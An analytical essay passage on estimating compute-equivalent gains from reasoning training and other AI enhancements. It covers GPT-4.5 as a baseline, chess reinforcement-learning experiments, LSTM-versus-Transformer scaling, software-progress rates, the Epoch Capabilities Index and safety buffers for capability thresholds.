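Skeptics, including Toby Ord, mostly accept that prediction error may have kept falling at the expected rate, but they argue that the decline now brings smaller improvements than it used to. Researchers needed new benchmarks to measure GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but did not need them for GPT-4.5. One explanation is that GPT-4 had already learned from most of the best text, so later runs add less valuable material. User reports are mixed at best. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57%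 to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question, while Interconnects describes informal polls in which most people preferred GPT-4o's writing.

Defenders of GPT-4.5 answer that the comparison is unfair. Compute grew about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a tenfold increase is only half a generation. People also compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o1, which had two years of better post-training, rather than with the GPT-4 of March 2023. The improvement over GPT-4 is large, and defenders credit GPT-4.5 with ten times GPT-4's score on SWE-bench.

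Even that comparison is hard to make properly, because Epoch AI could find no GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 or Mock AIME scores for the original GPT-4 and had to substitute later versions. The June 2023 version scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, 36.5 points below GPT-4.5. If a tenfold increase in compute explained the whole gap, the slope would be almost three times Llama's, but the gap also reflects two years of better methods. Chow allows for these by assuming that efficiency improves fourfold each year, so GPT-4.5 has 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 times the effective compute. The gain is then about 17 points per tenfold increase, still slightly steeper than the Llama line. Chow reports that this second method gave very similar results to the first across benchmarks.

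I think the scores favour Chow. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a model can be exactly on a shallow curve and still be poor value. GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o when it came out, and a much cheaper reasoning model beat it at mathematics and code. For a compute-equivalent gain, only GPT-4.5's position relative to the curve matters, and no published benchmark result puts it clearly below the curve. But with only one model, whose compute is uncertain, we can't tell whether the curve will keep rising or start to flatten just beyond it.

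### Why better tests are scarce

GPT-5 would have been the natural next test, but OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Reasoning training then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training achieves the same overall performance.

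That tenfold saving matches Ho and Berg's central estimate, which Epoch AI calls a rough figure from limited data, so the illustration is not independent evidence for a gain of ten. The illustration does explain OpenAI's choice. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and more time than the company had, and competitors were ahead on coding. Other developers behaved similarly, and most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

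Hardware also limited the size of pretraining runs. Josh You, writing for Transformer, estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, but it needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. He didn't expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027. A plain model trained with 10^27 FLOP would have about 26 times GPT-4o's estimated compute, so it could be used to check a gain of 10 or 20 for o1, but not one of 170.

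Grok 4 is a poor test of a curve for pretrained models because it is a reasoning model. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total and scored 146.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, below GPT-5's 150.0. Some observers took this as a sign that more compute had stopped helping, though Transformer notes that some people blame weaker algorithms. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but any such model can test the curve only if its developer publishes scores from before the reasoning training.

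### The disappearance of plain baselines

Researchers also need plain models for the lower part of the curve, and these are becoming hard to identify. Epoch AI ends its series of non-reasoning models with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and, for simplicity, counts every later model as a reasoning model.

Some later models labeled as non-reasoning score surprisingly high. In July 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-235B in separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions, which score 139.0 and 144.8 on the index. The Instruct version is slightly ahead of GPT-4.5. Only 22 billion of its parameters are active for each token, so by the usual formula it would have needed nearly 2,000 trillion training tokens to use as much compute as GPT-4.5, far more text than any developer has. Better pretraining methods must partly explain how it scored higher with less compute. Alibaba may also have trained it with techniques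 or data from its reasoning models, despite the non-reasoning label.

DeepSeek's V3, another nominally plain model, was trained partly on the outputs of an early reasoning model. Its index score rose from 133.1 in the December 2024 version to 137.1 in the March 2025 version, which corresponds to more than a threefold increase in compute on the Llama line. Most of the rise probably came from post-training, because three months is a short time to pretrain a much larger model.

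Reasoning data can enter even earlier, in the pretraining text. *CCI4.0* (2025) describes a Chinese and English pretraining collection that includes chains of thought. A small model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens of this material, assigned steadily higher probability to correct reasoning as training went on, although it did not yet reliably generate that reasoning. A family of models pretrained on such data would improve at reasoning with more pretraining compute, and its baseline curve would already include part of the enhancement.

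GPT-4.5 may not be an entirely clean test either. According to its system card, OpenAI developed techniques for training larger models "with data derived from smaller models". The card mentions these techniques in connection with steerability and conversation, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether any of the smaller models were reasoning models. GPT-4.5 may also have helped train later small models. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should then include the compute of the larger model that wrote its data. Including it would move many recent plain models far to the right on the compute axis.

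Testing raw base models, before any post-training, doesn't solve the problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* shows that raw models come close to the best scores of post-trained models with the same compute on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, but fall far short on MATH Level 5. Measuring the gains from reasoning training against a raw baseline would therefore include all the gains in mathematics that come from ordinary instruction tuning.

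At the same compute, the best achievable score on MATH Level 5 also kept rising from one release period to the next, while the curves for four of the other five benchmarks stayed nearly fixed. An old curve is therefore a reasonable substitute for a new one on knowledge tests. On mathematics, where reasoning models gain most, comparing a new reasoning model with old plain models overstates the gain by including unrelated improvements, and comparing it with new plain models that have learned from reasoning data understates it.

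## What do controlled experiments show?

At the frontier, GPT-4.5 is nearly the only plain model large enough to test an extended curve. Researchers who work with small models can train the larger plain model themselves, keep the data and method fixed, and measure how a gain changes as pretraining grows, though with far less compute than any commercial model uses.

### Reinforcement learning on chess puzzles

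*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* applies the full training process for a reasoning model to chess instead of language. The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They used 11 compute budgets, from 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

They then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 chess puzzles with worked reasoning. The reasoning lists possible continuations of the game, followed by the chosen solution, and contains no words. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning to 36 pretrained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

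The main analysis covers 554 test puzzles of medium to high difficulty, rated between 1600 and 2400. The score is the chance of solving a puzzle in a single attempt. It depends closely on the pretraining loss, L, which is the model's error in predicting moves from games it hasn't seen. The researchers fitted these formulas:

score before reinforcement learning = 14.62 × 10^(−4.30 L)

score after 10^18 FLOP of it = 0.020 + 214.95 × e^(−14.58 L)

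score after 10^20 FLOP of it = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

They didn't calculate a compute-equivalent gain, but the formulas are enough to estimate one. The remaining step is to convert loss into compute. A version of the Chinchilla law fitted to the chess models has a floor of 0.412, which no amount of pretraining can get below. If model size and data are in balance, the distance from the floor shrinks as roughly the fourth root of compute. So if L′ is the loss at which a model without reinforcement learning would match the enhanced score,

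gain = ((L − 0.412) / (L′ − 0.412))^3.97.

For example, a model with a loss of 0.55 scores 6.3% before reinforcement learning and 9.1% after 10^18 FLOP of it. Without reinforcement learning, a model would need a loss of about 0.513 to score 9.1%. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore (0.138 / 0.101)^3.97, or about 3.4.

The table shows the same for other losses. Each row is a point on the fitted curves rather than an individual model, and scores are percentages. The second column shows how much more pretraining compute each point requires than the one in the top row.

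| Loss | Relative pretraining compute | Score before | Score after 10^18 FLOP | Gain | Score after 10^20 FLOP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 11 |
| 0.55 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 14.2 | 36 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 23 | 24.2 | 2 million |
| 0.45 | 570 | 17.0 | 32.4 | undefined | 43.1 | undefined |

More pretraining alone can match reinforcement learning when the starting model is weak but, according to these fits, not when it is strong. A model at the floor of 0.412 would score about 25% without reinforcement learning, and the models in the bottom row score well above that. With 10^18 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the gain rises tenfold from the first row to the third and is undefined after that.

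A real ceiling is plausible here because pretraining teaches the model to predict what people play, and a perfect predictor of human moves would also make human mistakes. Reinforcement learning rewards the best move whether or not a person would have found it.

### How far to trust the chess figures

The estimated gain of 2 million is very unreliable. It depends on the difference between two losses, 0.414 and 0.412, and the researchers give the floor an uncertainty of 0.009. Lowering the floor by 0.009, with everything else unchanged, cuts the gain to about 5,000, and raising it by the same amount makes the gain undefined. The formula for scores before reinforcement learning is also the weakest of the three, since it explains only 70% of the variation between models.

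The column for 10^20 FLOP is also less reliable than the column for 10^18, because its scores for the smaller models are extrapolated along a fitted line. Reinforcement learning ran for at most 5,000 steps, which comes to less than 2 × 10^19 FLOP for the 50-million-parameter model even if every answer had the maximum length.

All the gains are probably overestimated, because the baseline is weaker than it could be. The baseline scores come from models fine-tuned on worked reasoning, but fine-tuning on the solutions alone gave better single-attempt scores and would make a fairer baseline. The researchers also left out an intended adjustment for long inputs during fine-tuning, and restoring it improved the scores, particularly for small models.

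A compute-equivalent gain counts only pretraining compute, which is reasonable when the enhancement uses little compute. In this study, the 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning exceeded the largest pretraining budget. In the best split of a fixed compute budget, the share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. Even the best splits therefore spent most of their compute on pretraining, though larger models got more from reinforcement learning.

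The gain also depends on what the score measures. When models were scored on whether any of 16 attempts at a puzzle succeeded, reinforcement learning barely raised the larger models' scores and sometimes lowered them slightly. Extra pretraining was often a better use of compute. By this measure, the gain is close to 1 for the same models whose single-attempt gain is large or undefined.

The researchers looked at individual moves to find out why. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted a correct move that the fine-tuned model had given a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves. A model that puts more probability on the moves it already prefers does better with one attempt but gains little from sixteen.

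### Predicting the largest models from the smaller ones

In the chess study, the researchers tested extrapolation directly by removing all the runs of one model size, refitting their formulas to the remaining sizes, and predicting the scores of the removed runs. The typical error was between 1.3 and 1.7 points when they left out the models with 20, 50 or 200 million parameters, and 4.8 points when they left out the 680-million-parameter models.

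That is about three times the error for a model only about three times larger than the next one down. The baseline on these puzzles rises from 10.4% to 17.0% as pretraining compute grows 28-fold, so an error of 4.8 points corresponds to roughly a tenfold difference in compute. The formulas came from a uniform set of models with known compute, which is much better data than anyone has for commercial models.

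Models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning, a pattern that held up better than the predictions did. Each tenfold increase in pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the score gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

The researchers also tested whether this happens with language. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on a mixture of mostly mathematical web pages and saved 14 versions at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Each version then got the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The versions with more pretraining again finished higher and improved faster. Because the experiment used only one model size, it can't give a gain for a balanced family, but it suggests that the chess result isn't specific to chess.

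### Reasoning and ordinary fine-tuning at equal compute

The Qwen2.5 experiment is the closest of these studies to practical language models. Its highest lower bound is a more than 4.7-fold gain in pretraining compute. That bound depends on the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model scoring only 1.8 points higher than the ordinary 14-billion-parameter model on open-ended mathematics.

When the researchers gave each approach the same amount of fine-tuning compute across 18 benchmarks, ordinary fine-tuning was at or near the best in most cases, because that compute could fine-tune a larger model on short answers. Reasoning scored better only on open-ended tasks, and only with models of at least 7 billion parameters.

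So the same enhancement can have a gain of more than 4.7 when only pretraining counts, and below 1 when only fine-tuning counts.

Fine-tuning on ordinary answers first and then on a portion of the reasoning data, between 25% and 50% of the total, gave most of the improvement from using all of it, with much less compute. When the two kinds of data were mixed from the start and reasoning made up less than half, the models outperformed those fine-tuned only on ordinary answers and still wrote short answers. Above half, they used long reasoning on everything. Gains measured from the mixed models that wrote short answers therefore need no correction for extra thinking time, unlike the gains for o1 or Claude.

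These models learned by imitating a stronger model's answers, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The two methods can produce very different scores in small models. DeepSeek reported an average score of 71.6 for a small model that learned from R1's answers and 58.5 for a counterpart that had only reinforcement learning.

### A gain that grows with scale

The clearest measurement of a growing gain comes from an older change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Most language models before the Transformer were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds on the same web text, at sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate of each separately.

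In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A revised version a year later raised these figures to the 7.9 and 29 given earlier. In both versions, a thirtyfold increase in compute roughly quadrupled the gain.

The revision gives the fitted curves, which show where the growth comes from. With compute C in FLOP, the loss above a floor of 1.9 is

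Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067).

The Transformer's loss falls faster. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives a gain proportional to C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The table shows the calculated gain at several scales.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Gain | Compute the LSTM would need (FLOP) |
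|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 | 6 × 10^15 |
| 3 × 10^16 | 23 | 7 × 10^17 |
| 10^18 | 90 | 9 × 10^19 |
| 10^23 | 7,900 | 8 × 10^26 |

A researcher who measured the gain at 10^15 FLOP and assumed it stayed constant would underestimate the gain at 10^23 FLOP by a factor of more than 1,000, if the formula holds that far.

Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested had small gains that stayed about the same across scales. A newer activation function (the operation that makes each layer non-linear) had a gain of 1.17, and a better way of encoding word order had a gain of 1.44. A Transformer with four such improvements removed had almost the same exponent as the modern one, 0.089 against 0.093. Extrapolating those gains would be fairly safe, but it takes experiments at several scales to know whether a change's gain stays constant.

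### From 10^17 to 10^23

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the scale of notable recent models, around 10^23 FLOP, and added estimates for improvements they hadn't tested. In the first version of the paper, they estimated a total gain of 21,400 over the LSTM.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, took the growth of the gain seriously but criticised its extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP. The experiments ran from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs stayed under 10^17. Ho described this as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" and pointed out that the growth of the gain might itself change with scale.

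The problem is worse for the LSTM than for the Transformer. If a Transformer with 10^23 FLOP has a gain of 20,000, the LSTM that matches it would need 2 × 10^27 FLOP, ten orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM in the experiments used. The figure of 26 also seems to depend on a short extrapolation, because an LSTM would need almost 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match the Transformer at that point, about eight times the limit Ho gives. Of the three figures, only 6.3 lies clearly within the measured range for both architectures.

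The revised paper estimates a total gain of 3,360 by 2023 and tests how sensitive that estimate is. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the curves fixed to the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponents without fixing the curves to any measurement, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

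Fitting errors are tiny by comparison, with 95% confidence intervals of at most 0.001 on the exponents. Yet the first version of the paper put the total by 2023 at 6,930, about double the revised figure, even though its directly measured gains were slightly lower. As with Minerva, a good fit within the range of the data is little evidence of accuracy far outside it.

The estimated gain depends as much on the quality of the baseline as on the curve. LSTM researchers used to recommend dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Gundlach and colleagues found that removing it lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. By their formula, that improvement is equivalent to about eight times the compute, more than the 6.3-fold gain they measured for the Transformer. If they had kept dropout, they would have greatly overstated the Transformer's advantage. They acknowledge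 that a more thorough search for settings might shrink the gap between the two architectures or change how it grows.

### Gains that shrink before they grow

The exponent can even change sign. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models and relatively little for more text. The Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022, finding that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla law was true and calculated the gain from switching to the newer advice.

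Their formula gives a gain of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP. The gain falls to 1.0 at 10^19, where the two recommendations coincide, and rises to 7 at 10^23. Someone who measured it only at 10^16, 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP would see it shrink steadily and would probably conclude that the change was useless for large models.

Small experiments can miss a gain for simpler reasons. In a May 2025 guest post for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson described tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, in which three changes that help at any scale had a combined gain of about 3.5. He argued that the largest historical gains, of 10 to 50 or more, came from changes that show little benefit until models are large. One example is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Its benefits weren't obvious when researchers first tested it on small models in 2019, because small models rarely run out of memory.

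The evidence for this division is weaker than the evidence for the LSTM result, because Josephson's team ran experiments at only one size and relied on published work to decide which changes need scale. One of their three changes, FlashAttention, speeds up computation on the chip without reducing the number of operations, so the 3.5 isn't strictly a gain in FLOP.

### What carries over to large models

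The gain probably also grows with pretraining in commercial models. Reinforcement learning helped better-pretrained models more in chess and in the small mathematics experiment, and the compute-saving gain from reasoning grew with size in the Qwen2.5 models. If so, a gain of 10 estimated for a reasoning model built on GPT-4o wouldn't be a reliable estimate for one built on a base with ten times the compute. In the chess fits, the gain rose from 2 to 23 when pretraining increased twentyfold.

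The numbers from chess don't apply to language models, and the researchers warn against reading their exponents as predictions for them. Chess models use a vocabulary of 81 tokens, a computer can check every move exactly, and no knowledge of the world is involved. The ceiling on pretraining may also be specific to chess. Ordinary games record the moves people made, including mistakes, while the text that language models learn from includes textbooks, corrected solutions and proofs. More pretraining could therefore teach a language model things that more games can't teach a chess model. GPT-4.5 improved steadily over smaller plain models, with no sign of a ceiling like the one in chess, but it is only one model on a short stretch of the curve.

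Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats gains that grow with compute as only weak evidence against extrapolating past progress. That seems about right for reasoning training too. The small experiments make a constant gain doubtful, but they don't provide a curve for estimating the gain at 10^26 FLOP.

Ho would like to see the LSTM experiment repeated with more compute, including the effects of better data and post-training. An equivalent experiment for reasoning models would compare plain models at several scales, each with and without the same reinforcement learning, and leave the largest plain model out of the fit until the end. The chess study already has most of this design, and it takes modest compute by the standards of a large developer. Running 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 50-million-parameter model took about 160 GPU-hours, or roughly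 20 hours on the researchers' eight Nvidia H200 chips.

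## Can these estimates be used to measure overall AI progress?

Forecasters often want one figure for how fast AI is improving, and a common choice is effective compute, which is the compute used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gains from better methods and data. If a developer uses 10^26 FLOP and its methods are five times as efficient as those of a reference year, its effective compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the amount it would have needed with the old methods.

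A compute-equivalent gain is a multiplier on effective compute. A reasoning gain of 10 makes effective compute ten times larger, and any error in the gain causes the same proportional error in the effective compute estimate.

### What the estimates of software progress cover

Researchers call the growth of the efficiency multiplier "software progress" and usually measure it as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. In a February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found that the published central estimates for pretraining range from 3 to 20 times a year, with error bars from about 1.1 to 300 times.

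One way to get an estimate is to pick a capability level, list the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line through them. MIRI did this for models from 2023 to 2025. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. MIRI's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Such lines often rest on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute, and a line through the two implies a reduction of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, per year.

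The other way is to fit a statistical model of compute, capability and release date. Ho's 2024 paper did this and found a growth rate of 3 times a year for pretraining. It assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, which Ho now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Both approaches estimate the compute-saving gain, which is how much less compute it takes to reach a capability level that some model has already reached, so no score is ever out of range. Effective compute needs the gain in the other direction, since it describes how far a frontier model has moved beyond what the old methods could do with the same compute. Ho gives an example where the two gains differ. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities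 with 3% of its compute. That is a saving of more than thirtyfold, but imitation doesn't help a developer surpass the best model available to imitate.

Little of this evidence covers post-training. Three of the four main studies include some gains from it, but their results mostly reflect pretraining. Ho's table has three other entries for post-training. Two are gains from particular techniques, which are 5 to 30 times for most individual enhancements, as found by Davidson and colleagues, and an estimated 10 times or so for early reasoning models. The third is Anthropic's figure of 3 times per year, the only yearly rate. Anthropic describes it as an informal estimate and doesn't explain it.

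Ho guesses that the gain, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but says the numbers might be different on another day. At 10 times a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold gain, which Ho finds hard to explain by changes in architecture alone. Better training data and a few changes whose gains grow with scale, such as the switch to Transformers, probably account for much of it.

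### How the reasoning gain changes the total

Any estimate of overall progress from GPT-4 to o1 depends on the size of the reasoning gain. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, 1.76 years later. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4o, the probable base of o1, took about 3.8 × 10^25, a 1.9-fold increase. If pretraining methods improved threefold a year, they added another factor of 3^1.76, or 6.9. Together, these gains would have increased effective compute 13-fold before counting reasoning.

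The table multiplies 6.9 by different values of the reasoning gain. The last column gives the yearly rate of software progress, (6.9 × gain)^(1/1.76).

| Reasoning gain | Growth in effective compute, GPT-4 to o1 | Software progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 13 | 3 |
| 10 | 130 | 11 |
| 100 | 1,300 | 41 |
| Known only to exceed 7 | more than 90 | more than 9 |

A gain of 10 gives a rate close to Ho's central guess, and a gain of 100 gives a rate near the top of Ho's interval. The last row uses the lower bound on o1's GPQA gain derived from GPT-4.5, so the total is also only a lower bound. If the gain is undefined on a benchmark, the total is undefined too.

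The choice of benchmark matters as much as the choice of curve. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, o1's gain was only about 2, so the same calculation gives a growth of 26.

The uncertainty shrinks over longer periods. Raising the gain from 10 to 100 multiplies the yearly rate by 3.7 over 1.76 years, but by only about 1.5 over six years. Estimates that cover only the last few years are therefore the most uncertain. They are also risky to use in forecasts, because a developer can introduce reasoning training only once. Projecting a rate of 11 or 41 a year forward means assuming that an equally large improvement will come along every couple of years.

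### An index without a ceiling

Part of the trouble comes from using single benchmarks, which have a maximum score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on a common scale by combining many benchmarks. They assume that each model has one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

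A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The researchers find the values that together best reproduce all the known scores, which in this paper were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Since only differences between C and D matter, they fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

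On this scale, GPT-4.5 is at 2.09 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 89% and 93% on WinoGrande, which barely separates them, but 22% and 73% on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.4 and a slope of 4. Harder benchmarks can still distinguish models that score near 100% on easier ones, so capability on this scale can keep rising even though every benchmark stops at 100%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with newer data, and now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and notes that the index has no maximum. Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts scores for lucky guesses and for known rates of errors in the questions, such as 43% in an early version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

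The index is also a single number, which hides differences between subjects. In September 2026, for example, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Epoch AI uses each model's best score at any level of thinking effort, so a reasoning model's position on the index includes the benefit of long thinking, and the index alone isn't enough to separate out that benefit.

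### Converting the index into compute

Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b.

k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of its methods and data. The estimate of k comes from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, since the models within each family share a training recipe. The average is 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units. That average is then used to calculate b for every model with a compute estimate. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

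The value of k varies across the three families, from 0.12 for Llama 3.1 to 0.20 for Llama 2. Together with the uncertainty in b, this puts the estimated gain anywhere from 1 to 50 times a year. When Ho and colleagues instead fitted one line to all models with known compute, k rose to 0.22 and the estimated gain among the most capable models fell to 2.7 times a year. A direct search for models that matched earlier ones with less compute gave a median of about 10, with results from 2 to 400. Ho and colleagues also assume that better methods raise b without changing k, which makes the gain the same at every scale. They say they lack the data to test this assumption.

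The same equation can give a compute-equivalent gain for a single model, because a gap of g units corresponds to a factor of e^(g/k) in compute. The table lists this factor for three gaps in the paper's scores.

| Slope taken from | k | GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 (0.32 units) | GPT-4o to o1 (0.51 units) | GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (0.56 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| Average | 0.168 | 7 | 21 | 28 |
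| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 14 | 70 | 110 |

The first gap, between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, can be used to check the method because neither model is enhanced. The average slope implies that GPT-4.5 used 7 times as much compute as GPT-4o, and separate estimates of the two models' compute give a ratio of 6.6. The close agreement is partly luck, because the ratio could be anything from about 2 to 11 and OpenAI also improved its methods between the two models.

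The gain for o1 is between 13 and 70, a narrower range than on single benchmarks, where it went from 2 on SimpleQA to 170 on GPQA and higher still on the AIME. Much of the narrowing comes from averaging, because the index combines subjects where reasoning helps a great deal with subjects where it hardly helps. The figure for GPT-5 may reflect more than reasoning training, since it includes any other improvements OpenAI made in the five months between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 also used less compute than GPT-4.5, so none of its lead came from a larger run.

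### Does any plain model score as high?

GPT-4.5 is the highest-scoring pretrained model in Epoch AI's current figures, at 137.6. The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, scored 135.8 and 136.6, so their compute-equivalent gains can still be estimated by comparison with pretrained models. GPT-4o scored 128.8, and GPT-4.5 used 6.6 times as much compute. Interpolating between these two models gives o1-preview a gain of about 4.

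Every later leader is out of range. The full o1 scored 142.7, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Some models released after GPT-4.5 arguably count as plain. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 140.6 in July 2025, four months before the company released a separate "Thinking" version. GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026, scored 143.6, against 158.7 for GPT-5.5. Even if all three count as plain, the best reasoning models are more than 20 points ahead of them.

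GPT-6 Astra scores 28 index points above GPT-4.5, while plain models gained only 11 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Based on the two anchor models, one unit of the paper's scale is roughly 24 index points, so a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 9.2 points, or between 7 and 11 across the three Llama families. At 9.2 points, a plain model would need about 1,200 times GPT-4.5's compute to match GPT-6 Astra. That factor is about 390 using the highest of the three Llama values and 20,000 using the lowest.

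The middle figure implies a training run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP, about 600 times as large as Grok 4's. By the usual rule of thumb, it would need over 1,000 trillion tokens of text, compared with 45 trillion for Grok 4. The index always returns a finite number, but nobody could carry out a training run this large.

The index removes the ceiling but still requires extrapolation. It now relies on capability rising linearly with the logarithm of compute, rather than on the shape of one benchmark's curve, and no one has observed that linear relationship above a score of about 138. GPT-4.5 would probably get almost nothing right on the benchmarks that separate a score of 160 from one of 166, so they provide little evidence about how a larger plain model would perform.

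### Two trends instead of one

Epoch AI fits one line through the record-setting reasoning models and another through the record-setting non-reasoning models. As given earlier, these lines rise by 14 and 6 points a year. If reasoning training had only multiplied effective compute once, the gap between the lines would be constant. The table shows the gap at three dates and converts it into compute at 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a range from the other compute slopes.

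| Date | Plain trend | Reasoning trend | Gap in points | Equivalent factor in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 | 3 (3 to 5) |
| February 2025 | 135.5 | 143.8 | 8.3 | 8 (6 to 18) |
| June 2026 | 143.7 | 161.9 | 18.2 | 95 (46 to 590) |

The first two rows lie within the period covered by both series. By the end of that period, Epoch AI's 90% prediction intervals for the two trends had just stopped overlapping. The third row extends the plain-model trend more than 15 months past its last model, so its "hundredfold" figure depends on a plain model that no developer has released.

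These factors measure the distance between two frontiers, which is not quite a compute-equivalent gain. The reasoning models differ from the plain ones in their data, base models and amount of thinking. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that the split isn't clean, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and compute per answer over the same few months.

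That report compared eight trend shapes on four measures of capability and judged each shape by how well it predicted later models. On three measures, two separate lines predicted best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and growth two to three times as fast afterward. These measures were the index itself, a mathematics index, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The fourth, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, though the measure also has just a year of data from before reasoning models.

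The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, so an estimate of overall progress based on them may overstate progress in other areas. Such an estimate also can't use a fixed factor of 10 for reasoning, because the advantage has grown each year.

### Safety margins

People who test models for dangerous capabilities face the same uncertainty with higher stakes, because users and other companies can keep improving a model, often cheaply, after its developer has tested and released it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound on what the model could do later. They also propose a safety buffer, in which protective measures such as restricted access start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous.

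A compute-equivalent gain seems like a natural way to set the size of the buffer. Suppose that plain models become dangerous at 10^27 FLOP, and a regulator wants protection in place for any model that a later enhancement could raise to that level. Protection should then start at 10^27 FLOP divided by the largest expected gain. With the lower bound of 7 for o1 on GPQA, the threshold is 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-4o is well below it. With the extrapolated gain of 170, the threshold is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and both GPT-4o and GPT-4 are above it.

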